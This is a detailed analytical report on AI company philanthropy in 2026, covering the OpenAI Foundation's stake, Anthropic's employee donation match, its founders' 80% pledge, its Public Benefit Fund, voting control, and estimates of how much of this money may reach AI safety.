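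The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other nonprofits and foundations worry about independence and accountability. The foundation describes itself as a separate corporation that operates independently of the company. That is legally true, but three of the five senior staff Taylor announced in March had worked at OpenAI. Taylor argues that the shared boards keep governance focused on the mission. This argument has some merit, because directors who never saw the company's plans could hardly supervise it. Still, the attorneys general evidently thought the boards should not overlap completely.

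Critics also suspect that the foundation will spend its money in ways that benefit the company. Using AI to look for Alzheimer's treatments shows the technology at its best, and one of the foundation's programmes helps nonprofits adopt AI tools. The foundation says recipients of its community grants can choose any AI tool or none. A good treatment for Alzheimer's would be valuable even if it also improved the company's reputation.

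A narrower worry for AI safety is that the foundation may not support work on laws that would bind AI companies. Taylor's plans for model safety mention independent tests, industry standards and foundational research, but not legislation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules it thinks would unduly delay AI development. OpenAI says they gave the money in a personal capacity. The foundation could support both research and legislation, as Coefficient does, so its first large model safety grants will be a better test of its independence than anything it has published.

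### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

Some critics care more about how much money the foundation should have had than about how it spends its money. Under the old rules, the nonprofit was entitled to all returns above the investors' caps, whereas it now owns about a quarter of the company, however much the company is worth.

Suppose the caps had allowed investors and staff to take $1 trillion in total. (The real figure is not public, and this example ignores dilution and any ordinary share that the nonprofit had below the caps.) If OpenAI were worth $900 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules and would receive $234 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old rules and would receive $1.3 trillion under the new ones, plus whatever the warrant brings. The nonprofit would receive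 the same amount under both sets of rules if OpenAI were worth about $1.35 trillion.

So the nonprofit gave up its claim to the profits of extreme success in exchange for a large stake that is valuable even if OpenAI's success is ordinary. That may be a sensible trade for a charity that wants to spend money soon. But OpenAI introduced the caps because it thought its technology might produce extreme wealth, and in that case most of the extra money will now go to shareholders. The price of staff equity also suggests that some value moved away from the nonprofit. OpenAI's units sold for about $430 each in a tender offer shortly before the restructuring and were worth roughly $483 shortly after it. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) attributes the increase partly to the nonprofit's smaller claim on future profits.

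OpenAI responds, with good reason, that it needs enormous amounts of capital and that investors want ordinary shares. SoftBank could have cut its part of the 2025 funding round if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. A quarter of a company that can pay for its computers may well be worth more than all the distant profits of one that can't. It is hard to tell from outside whether the nonprofit could have bargained for more than 26%, because nearly the same directors sat on both sides of the deal.

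Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor who co-wrote the study of donor-advised funds and lobbying, told WTOP News that people focus too much on the money and should also ask whether OpenAI's products serve humanity as its founders intended. By that standard, the foundation's most valuable asset may be its power over the company, which it could use to slow a dangerous model even though doing so would not add to its grant budget.

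### Gifts of shares by OpenAI's staff

OpenAI's employees also own equity, and the foundation has no say over what they do with it. While the company was private, they could give it away only when the company opened a donation round, as it did in 2021 and 2022. The next round came about 18 months late, which frustrated many employees, partly because Anthropic was offering to match its employees' gifts.

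The donation round finally opened in November 2025, after the restructuring eased restrictions on the equity. Current and former employees could donate vested (fully earned) equity. Some who had received six-figure packages in 2019 could give millions. Eligible donors had only a short time to decide how much to give and work out the details, and the company advised them to consult tax or financial advisers first.

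The delay mattered most to people who wanted to sell some of their equity and donate some. A Californian in the top tax brackets with 2,000 long-held units that had cost almost nothing would have received $860,000 by selling them in the tender offer at $430, leaving about $541,000 to donate after tax. Donating the units a few weeks later at $483 would have given the charity $966,000. An employee who did not know that a donation round was coming could easily have sold instead.

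The amount staff gave in the three rounds does not seem to be public. It is also unclear how much of it reached AI safety, since money can stay in a donor-advised fund for years. Once OpenAI lists and any lock-up ends, its employees will no longer have to wait for the company to open a round.

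## Anthropic employees' pledged shares and the company's match

For every share an Anthropic employee gives to charity, the company adds one to three more. About half of the staff take part, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). At the price of the November 2026 listing, their pledges and the company's match come to roughly $66 billion. The employees and the company still hold most of these shares, and the share price fell by about a third from its opening level within eight days.

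### What the company matches

In 2022, Anthropic's job adverts promised to match each share an employee donated with three more, on up to half of the employee's equity grant. Anthropic offered later hires a one-for-one match on up to a quarter of their grant, but people who had joined and pledged on the old terms kept them. Informal accounts often date the change to 2025. Protos reports that the matching plan filed with Anthropic's prospectus applies the one-for-one rate to everyone whose offer letter dates from 17 May 2024 or later.

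The old terms cost Anthropic very little when it offered them. FTX paid the equivalent of about $1.12 a share in the spring of 2022, so 150,000 matching shares were then worth around $170,000. At the listing price of $83, they are worth $12.5 million.

Anthropic makes its matching gifts in Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares carry the same economic rights as the ones the public can buy but have no vote, and they generally turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. The lack of a vote therefore hardly matters to a charity that plans to sell.

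Pledging also gives employees some influence over the company. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic value but lets them vote on a few governance matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares each employee has pledged to charity, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. An employee might therefore pledge to gain votes, though the match of up to three to one is probably a much bigger attraction.

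### One employee with 100,000 shares

Suppose an employee has a grant of 100,000 shares, all of them vested, and gives as many as the company will match.

| | Offer letter before 17 May 2024 | Offer letter from 17 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | 50,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Company adds | 150,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Charity receives | 200,000 shares | 50,000 shares |
| Value at $83 | $16.6m | $4.15m |
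| Employee keeps | 50,000 shares ($4.15m) | 75,000 shares ($6.2m) |

Under the old terms, charity receives twice the value of the whole grant. If a later employee also gave away half, charity would receive 75,000 shares, worth $6.2 million, because the company would match only the first 25,000.

The gap between the two groups is larger than the table shows, because grants of the same dollar value gave early employees far more shares. A $1 million grant at FTX's 2022 price was about 890,000 shares, which on the old terms could yield $148 million for charity at the listing price. A $1 million grant at the February 2026 price of $25.91 was about 38,600 shares, which on the new terms could yield $1.6 million.

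The match also makes giving very cheap for the employee. The Californian in the earlier tax example gives up $286,000 after tax by donating $1 million of shares instead of selling them. With the match, charity receives $4 million or $2 million for that sacrifice. Each dollar that charity receives then comes from these sources:

| | 3-for-1 match | 1-for-1 match |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 7 cents | 14 cents |
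| Federal and state governments, in tax they do not collect | 18 cents | 36 cents |
| Anthropic's shareholders | 75 cents | 50 cents |

This assumes that the employee can use the whole income tax deduction, which is often unrealistic for gifts of this size. Because of the 30% limit, an early employee who gives $4.15 million of shares would need about $13.8 million of income over the six years allowed to deduct the full gift. With no deduction, the employee's part rises to 16 cents on the old terms and 31 cents on the new ones.

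Newer staff, who get a less generous match, also tend to get worse tax treatment because they are more likely to hold restricted stock units. An employee who donates these shares immediately after vesting has no capital gain to avoid, so even with the match each dollar for charity costs about 33 cents.

### What employees have sold and given so far

In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. It paid the price set in its March 2025 funding round, which is $5.61 a share when adjusted for the later split. Someone who reached the $2 million limit sold about 357,000 shares, which would have been worth nearly $30 million at the listing.

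Anthropic arranged another sale in April 2026, at $25.91 a share. According to Protos, the sellers included Dario and Daniela Amodei and Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky. In May, investors paid $58.90 a share.

Selling shares in one of these offers raised much less for charity than donating them later would have. An early employee who sold 10,000 shares in April received $259,100 before tax. If the same employee had kept the shares and donated them in August, the company would have added 30,000 more, and charity would have received stock worth about $2.9 million at the board's valuation. Nobody selling in April could know that the price would more than double within weeks, and many employees had good reasons to want some cash after years of holding shares they could not sell.

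The August 2026 donations are the largest gifts of employee shares for which Anthropic has given a figure. The company recorded a $2 billion expense for its match that quarter and settled it in October with about 28 million Class N shares, or roughly $71 a share. The board's valuation included a discount because the shares did not yet trade publicly.

Those figures leave out the shares that employees themselves gave, which must number between 9 million, if the company matched each share with three, and 28 million, if it matched each with one. The lower end is more likely. Most restricted stock units depended on the listing as well as on four years of service, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains, so an employee paid only in such units had no vested shares to give in August. At the lower end, charities and donor-advised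 funds received about 37 million shares, worth $3.1 billion at the listing price. That is more than all funders together are likely to spend on AI safety in 2026, although this money can go to any cause.

These gifts are final, but pledged shares still belong to the employee, and the company owes its match only when the employee donates. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this, since the company recorded the $2 billion in the quarter when employees gave the shares, not when they pledged them. Pledges can therefore still fall through, but if an early employee drops a pledge of 50,000 shares, the employee keeps $4.15 million and charity loses $16.6 million, which anyone who cared enough to pledge will probably find hard to justify.

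### Where the $23 billion and $53 billion come from

The most widely quoted estimate of what employees will give comes from the news site TechCrunch, which puts their pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at about $53 billion. TechCrunch adds the company's own charitable fund, worth around $80 billion, for a total of $156 billion. That total excludes the founders' separate pledge to give away 80% of their shares.

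Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. At $95, roughly the price early on the first day of trading, 550 million shares are worth about $52 billion, so the full reserve is worth slightly more.

Getting from the match to the pledges takes one more number, because a reserved share can stand for a third of a pledged share or for a whole one. The $23 billion fits if about 84% of the reserved shares are for 3-for-1 matches:

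- 84% of 550 million is 462 million matching shares, which go with 154 million pledged shares.
- The other 88 million matching shares go with 88 million pledged shares.
- Employees have therefore pledged 242 million shares, worth $23 billion at $95.

The estimate of employees' pledges depends on the mix of match rates. If every pledged share qualified for three matching shares, employees would have pledged only 183 million shares, worth $17 billion, and if every one qualified for a single matching share, they would have pledged 550 million, worth $52 billion. The estimate of the company's match does not depend on the mix, since it requires only the reserve and a share price.

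Both figures move with the price, because the employees and the company will pay in shares:

| Share price | Employees' pledges | Company's match | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73 (low in late November) | $17.7bn | $40.2bn | $57.8bn |
| $83 (listing price) | $20.1bn | $45.7bn | $65.7bn |
| $95 (TechCrunch's price) | $23.0bn | $52.3bn | $75.2bn |
| $111.50 (opening trade) | $27.0bn | $61.3bn | $88.3bn |

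Some of this money may never arrive, because employees can pledge part of a grant before it vests, and people who leave a company normally lose their unvested shares. The reserve may also include the 28 million shares that Anthropic handed over in October, in which case about 5% of the match is already complete. Pledges made after 30 September add to the total. The board approved about 91 million new restricted stock units after the end of June. If everyone who got them pledged a quarter, the maximum allowed, that would add roughly 23 million pledged shares and as many from the company, or $3.8 billion at the listing price, which is small next to the pledges already made.

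Most of the expected money comes from pledges on the old terms and the company's match for them, which together make up 616 million of the 792 million shares, or 78%, by TechCrunch's figures. Probably several hundred people at most have the old terms, since Anthropic had a little over 800 employees in May 2025, a year after the cut-off. By September 2026 it had about 5,300. If the company gives to the charities that employees choose, as is normal with matching gifts, the people with the old terms will decide where about $51 billion goes. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to groups connected with effective altruism and AI safety research.

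Employees could still give far more than they have pledged. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that, under the draft prospectus, up to 316 million shares held by staff, former staff, consultants and directors other than the founders became eligible for sale on the first trading day. If that was the 10% of their holdings that the rules allowed, the group owns around 3.2 billion shares, and the 242 million pledged are less than 8% of them. Even allowing for the former staff and consultants in that total, this proportion is well below the half or the quarter that the company would match. Either the largest holders pledged little or the employees who did pledge chose less than the maximum.

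### The listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The listing was the largest ever. The company and a few existing holders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and a simultaneous private placement brought the total to about $107 billion. Nearly all of the money went to Anthropic, since existing holders sold only 23.65 million of the 980 million shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Counting all shares that exist or are already promised, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion.

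| Date | Price |
|---|---|
| 19 November, opening trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 |
| By 27 November, low | about $73 |

Anthropic's shares first closed below their listing price on 24 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. SpaceX, which listed in June, took 22 trading days to fall below its listing price. Investors had doubts about AI companies in general, and Anthropic had also sold many shares at once. The underwriters had already used their option to buy 147 million extra shares, which left them one fewer way to support the price. By late November, onvista's *Anthropic* (2026) said the shares might be stabilising at around $73.

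For the early employee with 100,000 shares, the maximum gift including the match was worth $22.3 million at the opening trade and $14.6 million at the low. The employee could not have made the gift at the higher value, because the lock-up prevented them from handing over most of the shares.

### When employees can hand over their shares

The lock-up releases employees' shares in stages:

| Date | Part of an employee's shares released |
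|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 10% |
| After the results for 2026, expected early in 2027 | Another 35% |
| After the results for the first quarter of 2027, or on 17 May 2027 if that comes sooner | The rest |

The founders must wait up to a year before most of their shares are released. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring, according to the Associated Press article carried by KSL. If the same stages apply to gifts and sales, the early employee in the example could give at most 45,000 shares by the time of the annual results, 5,000 short of the pledged 50,000. The later employee could give all 25,000 pledged shares by then, so the early staff, whose gifts matter most, would have to wait longer to complete theirs.

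After the lock-up, most employees will still not be able to sell freely. Mint reports that once the first two releases are over, they must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and that many must wait 60 days between making a plan and the first sale. They can set up a plan only in a five-day window around each set of quarterly results. Companies usually impose such restrictions only on senior managers. The rules further delay employees who want to sell shares and donate the cash, while those who donate the shares leave the selling to the charity.

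Many other holders will be free to sell at about the same time. Up to 3 billion shares could come onto the market after the first-quarter results, three times as many as Anthropic sold in the listing, though plenty of holders will keep theirs. The donations would add to the supply, since donor-advised funds usually sell quickly. The pledges and the match together amount to 792 million shares, about four-fifths of the number sold in the listing. Vesting will spread them over several years, but a charity that budgets at $83 a share is assuming that all these sales won't lower the price.

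### Who pays for the match

Anthropic pays for the match by creating new shares, so it spends no cash but the other owners end up with a smaller part of the company. The listing valuation implies roughly 18 billion shares. If Anthropic issues another 550 million and its total value stays the same, an investor's 1% stake, worth $15 billion, falls to 0.97% and loses about $440 million in value. Every existing holder's stake loses about 3% of its value, including those of employees who never donate, Tallinn, and the nonprofit that now holds Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake.

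When the loss fell depends on whether the 18 billion already includes the reserved shares. If it does, the price at the listing allowed for those shares, and the loss fell mainly on earlier owners. Class N shares have no vote, so the match reduces other owners' voting power only as charities sell them.

The match counts as an expense in Anthropic's accounts. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Without the $2 billion match, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, $2.46 billion for the quarter, which leaves out stock pay and non-cash charitable gifts, including the match. The match is still a real cost to owners. At the listing price, the remaining reserve would add more than $40 billion of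 expenses over the coming years, compared with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg presents the match as a cost to investors. Shareholders could reasonably object that they have no say in which charities benefit, and that some of the money may go to groups pressing for stricter rules on Anthropic. The best defence of the match is that it is a form of pay. Anthropic promised it to people it wanted to hire when the company was small and might well have failed, and some of them presumably accepted the job partly because of it. Anthropic could hardly withdraw the promise now without breaking faith with the people who built the company, and investors could read about it in the prospectus before they bought shares. The old terms may have been too generous, and Anthropic evidently thought so by May 2024, when it cut the rate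 for new staff.

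## The Anthropic founders' pledge and the company's Public Benefit Fund

Two larger blocks of Anthropic shares depend on a handful of people at the top of the company. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of what they own, which was worth about $112 billion at the listing price. In October 2026 the company also set aside 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion, for its Public Benefit Fund.

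### What 80% means for each founder

The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Their holdings were almost equal on 30 September 2026, ranging from 241.4 million shares for Daniela Amodei to 245.3 million for Dario, including some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

Before the listing, each founder planned to sell just over 3.3 million shares in it. The 23.65 million shares that existing holders sold are almost exactly seven times that, so the founders were apparently the only insiders who sold in the offering. Each received about $280 million. For an average founder the numbers look like this:

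| | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Owned before the listing | 243.1m | $20.2bn |
| Sold in the listing | 3.4m | $0.3bn |
| Pledged (80% of the rest) | 191.8m | $15.9bn |
| Kept | 47.9m | $4.0bn |

The seven founders' pledges, at $15.9 billion each, total $111 billion, close to the Associated Press figure of $112 billion. In January 2026 Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, so the pledges were then worth about $21 billion. Each $1 change in the share price now changes their total value by $1.3 billion, and at the late November low of about $73 they were worth $98 billion.

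Fortune's reporters describe the pledge both as 80% of the founders' wealth and as 80% of their equity. The two amounts are nearly the same today, since almost all of the founders' wealth is Anthropic stock, but they will diverge if the founders keep selling shares. If the pledge covers only equity, a founder could sell half of the shares, keep the cash, and give away 80% of the remainder, which is only 40% of the original holding.

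### Why the founders made the pledge

Dario Amodei explained the pledge in an essay in January 2026, giving inequality as his main reason. He feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). He pointed out that Musk was already richer than Rockefeller had been, even though most of AI's effect on the economy was still to come. He thought the wealthy were obliged to help, and he regretted that many people in the technology industry had come to see philanthropy as fraudulent or useless.

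The founders' interest in philanthropy is older than the company. According to KSL, Kaplan recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and talking about how to investigate which charitable causes do the most good, the central question of effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, who is married to a co-founder of GiveWell, told Fortune in June 2026 that philanthropy is part of how the founders think the company should be run.

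None of this commits the founders to AI safety. A founder who worries mainly about inequality might prefer cash transfers or help for people who lose their jobs, and one who follows GiveWell's approach might fund malaria nets. The first gift to become public fits a concern about inequality. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. The donor will probably give cash, because the founders' remaining shares are still locked up.

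### Whether the founders have to give

Canelakes reports that Anthropic describes the pledges in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They aren't legally binding, so a charity has no claim on a founder who changes their mind. The founders also have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to make this clear, since investors who expected a founder's shares to go to charity could otherwise complain if the founder sold them.

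The founders can't give most of their shares away yet because of a lock-up that lasts until 18 November 2027 at the latest. It can end sooner, after the results for the third quarter of 2027, and some of the shares will be released in about May. An employee who drops a pledge also loses the company's match, but a founder would lose mainly reputation, because the 550 million shares reserved for matching are far too few to cover the founders' 1.3 billion.

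The nearest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Its signatories promise to give away most of their wealth, during their lives or in their wills, and that promise is not binding either. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison have signed it. Critics told Fortune that most signatories had not yet followed through.

*Gilded Giving 2026*, by Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, examined the Giving Pledge in 2025, when it was 15 years old. Of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown 283%. Only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half of their wealth. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, eight had kept the pledge.

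The figures for living signatories are weak evidence of failure, because nobody who signed in 2010 promised to finish giving by 2025. The record of signatories who have died is better evidence, and eight of 22 fulfilling the pledge is a poor rate. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects AI donors to move faster than their predecessors, because they believe great danger and great benefits are close.

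Many signatories fell behind because their fortunes grew faster than they gave, as Moskovitz and Tuna's did. The Anthropic founders could easily fall behind the same way. A founder who gives away 5% of the remaining shares each year, the rate the law sets for private foundations, would take 31 years to give away 80%. At 10% a year, it would take 15 years. Even at 5%, the seven founders would together give about $7 billion in the first year.

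An early, irrevocable transfer, for instance to a donor-advised fund, would be the strongest evidence that the founders are serious about their pledge. The lock-up is a fair excuse for not having made one yet, but it ends next November.

### The objection about tax

Some members of Congress dislike gifts of this kind, mainly because nobody ever pays tax on the gain, according to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*. If the seven founders sold the pledged shares at $83 and paid top Californian rates, they would owe roughly $41 billion in tax, about $27 billion of it federal.

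The income tax deduction is worth much less to a founder than to an ordinary employee. Because the deduction is limited to 30% of income, a founder who gave away $16 billion at once would need $53 billion of income over six years to use the full deduction. Nearly all of a founder's tax advantage therefore comes from not paying tax on the gain in the donated shares.

### A fund that belongs to the company

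Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October, eight days before it published its prospectus. According to the prospectus, the company contributed 846.8 million shares, 5% of the fully diluted total on 30 June. The listing has since added new shares, so the fund's stake is now about 4.7%. The shares are Class N, which carry no vote (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*).

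Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the AI listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will be that large, but it is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving. For example, a limited liability company can freely send money to whole groups of people regardless of need, which a charity would struggle to do.

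The fund's form also means that it has no minimum payout, files no public tax return, and holds shares that no attorney general supervises as charitable assets. The attorneys general of California and Delaware do supervise the OpenAI Foundation's shares. Anthropic controls its fund, while the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, at least on paper.

Anthropic has in effect set aside some of its own shares. Other shareholders' stakes shrink only when the fund sells the shares or gives them away. Whether Anthropic could take back the shares in the fund depends on governance rules it has promised to publish in the coming months.

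In October Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The Chronicle of Philanthropy has since named three of the co-founders and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and co-founded IDinsight, which studies what works in development aid. He chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Skoll Foundation's *Neil Buddy Shah*. His background suggests that global health will have an advocate at the fund. As for independence, he is the only one of the four who isn't an Anthropic founder, and the trust he chairs elects most of the directors who decide whether the fund gets more shares.

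### How the fund could grow

The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price of $83, so the first trigger is $124.50, about 70% above the shares' late November low.

In October, Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted that Anthropic had not explained how it would calculate the milestones or whether the stake has a ceiling. After the first trigger, each milestone could be 50% above the previous one, or each could add another half of the original $83. The table shows both possibilities, assuming that the board approves every addition and that 2% means about 360 million shares.

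| Fund's stake | Trigger price, 50% above the last | Value of the stake | Trigger price, $41.50 above the last | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $83.00 | $70bn | $83.00 | $70bn |
| 7% | $124.50 | $150bn | $124.50 | $150bn |
| 9% | $186.75 | $293bn | $166.00 | $260bn |
| 11% | $280.13 | $540bn | $207.50 | $400bn |
| 13% | $420.19 | $961bn | $249.00 | $569bn |

At a share price of $250, the fund would own 9% of the company under the first reading and 13% under the second, a difference worth about $180 billion.

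The rule's best feature is that the public's stake grows if a few AI companies become enormously valuable, which is the scenario Amodei worries about. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant has a similar purpose but pays out only after a tenfold rise. Other shareholders lose little, since each addition costs them about 2% and follows a gain of 50%. The rule's weakness is that, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, which is a right, it lets Anthropic's directors decline to add shares. They might well be tempted to do so in a year when the company needs capital or investors are restless.

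Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee programme together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. But the founders' 1.34 billion shares, the fund's 847 million and the 792 million that employees and the company have promised add up to just under 3 billion, which is only 16% to 18% of the company's shares, depending on the share count used. At the listing price they are worth about $247 billion.

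### What the company has promised so far

When Anthropic announced the fund, it mentioned two possible uses, large donations to ordinary nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Its main example was workers who lose out to AI. Musk replied on X that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. At the listing price, that would have been a single payment of about $200 to each American, which is a fair argument for choosing narrower groups.

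The company's recent commitments look like this:

| Commitment | Amount | AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and other work on AI's effects on jobs | $200m | No |
| Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits | $150m | No |
| Bay Area nonprofits, through the San Francisco Foundation | $50m | No |
| Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards | $40m | Policy advocacy |

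Probably none of this money comes from the fund. UA.News calls the $200 million the fund's first commitment, but Anthropic says it had already promised the money. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the San Francisco money did not come from the fund. Anthropic pledged the Claude Corps money in June, four months before the fund existed. Canelakes found no timetable for distributing the fund's $70 billion.

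Claude Corps has the same problem as some of the OpenAI Foundation's programmes. At least 400 nonprofits host its fellows, and each gets $10,000 and free Claude credits, so the programme also brings in users for Anthropic's product.

The $40 million for Public First Action is the only item that plausibly counts as AI safety, and the fund may not pay for that kind of political spending. Anthropic has promised that nobody will use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad, though it can still spend its ordinary revenue on politics. It's unclear how broadly the ban applies. A strict reading would exclude think tanks that lobby a little, which do a good part of AI safety policy work.

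Anthropic's explanation of the fund gives AI safety groups another reason not to count on it. The company says it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit, and it presents the fund as a way to do things that don't fit inside the company. Donations to nonprofits that do safety research could still qualify. But three of Anthropic's founders are among the people choosing the grants, and anyone who accepts this division would probably look for causes further from the company's business.

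### Votes over shares that charities own

The founders are giving up much more wealth than control. They jointly own Founder LLC, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The share keeps that percentage however many ordinary shares the founders give away. The seven members vote the share by majority, so any four can decide how, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC.

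The ordinary shares also carry votes, and the founders own about 22% of them. If they give 80% of their ordinary shares to charities that keep them, outsiders would gain almost 9% of the company's total votes. Anthropic has already dealt with a smaller version of this. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the exhibits to its prospectus include two irrevocable proxies that give Dario Amodei the votes of two charities that own shares. A proxy authorises someone to vote another shareholder's shares, and a shareholder can't withdraw an irrevocable one if they disagree with how the holder votes.

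The charities keep the economic value of their shares and can presumably sell them like anyone else, but they lose the ability to vote against management, for example on a shareholder proposal about safety testing. This matters little now, since the special share would outvote them anyway. It may have mattered more before the listing, when the special share did not yet exist. The proxies are probably meant to keep gifts of stock from spreading votes among holders the company did not choose. The voteless Class N shares do the same for the match and the fund. If the founders attach similar proxies to their own gifts, they could give away $111 billion of stock without losing a vote until the charities sell.

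Anyone who thinks Anthropic is more careful than its competitors has a serious reason to support this arrangement, because it could let the founders refuse a profitable but dangerous release. Scattered charities, which have a duty to protect the value of their assets, might vote for it. Anthropic tells investors that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the structure is meant to let them put the public good above market pressure.

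But Amodei's argument for giving is based on the danger of concentrated wealth, and much of that danger comes from the power wealth brings. A founder who completes the pledge will still have about $4 billion at the listing price and one of seven votes over one of the world's most valuable companies. Three of the seven founders will also help decide where the fund's money goes.

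## Estimates of how much AI company wealth will reach AI safety

The published totals for AI company giving differ mainly because they count different things. Most do not show how much will go to AI safety.

| Estimate | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ransohoff, May 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and employees | $370bn, or $37bn to $100bn a year |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Public Benefit Fund, founders, employee programme | Roughly 20% of its shares, or $300bn at the listing price |
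| TechCrunch, November 2026 | Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges, company match | $156bn at $95 a share |
| AI safety estimate, mid-2026 | Only money for AI safety, and only from Anthropic shares | About 7% of the company, or $105bn at the listing price |

### Checking the totals against the disclosures

Ransohoff started with 26% of OpenAI, which is about $220 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. For Anthropic's founders, Ransohoff took 13% of a $900 billion valuation and applied the 80% pledge, which gives about $90 billion. For Anthropic's employees, Ransohoff used someone else's estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, made when the company was worth $350 billion. Scaling that estimate to a $900 billion valuation gives $51 billion to $103 billion, and Ransohoff used $60 billion to be conservative.

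Anthropic's prospectus now gives share counts for most of these pieces:

| | Ransohoff, May | At $83 a share | At $73 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (22% of $852bn) | $220bn | $190bn | $190bn |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $90bn | $111bn | $98bn |
| Employees' pledges and match | $60bn | $66bn | $58bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | did not exist | $70bn | $62bn |
| Sum | $370bn | $437bn | $408bn |

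Without the fund, the sum at the listing price is $367 billion, almost exactly Ransohoff's total. The match is partly luck, because the founders own a little over 9% of the company, not 13%, but a two-thirds rise in its value after May roughly offset the difference. If Ransohoff had scaled the original estimate of the employees' portion to the full listing valuation, the result would have been $86 billion to $171 billion, which is much too high.

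TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion covers 1.64 billion shares. Canelakes recalculated it at $144 billion, using a share price of $87.64. At $73 a share, it would be $120 billion. Canelakes also says the $144 billion is nearly a quarter of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. That compares shares that may take decades to spend with a single year of donations. If the owners paid out 10% a year, they would add a little over 2% to annual American giving.

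Pledges made since September, or gifts employees completed earlier, might explain some of the gap between Anthropic's 20% figure and the 16% to 18% in the disclosures.

### The payout rate

Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year assumes that owners will give away 10% of their $370 billion each year. Ransohoff called this rate fairly conservative, since foundations pay out 5% to 9% and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. The higher estimate of about $100 billion assumes that both companies double in value and that worried donors raise the rate to 15%.

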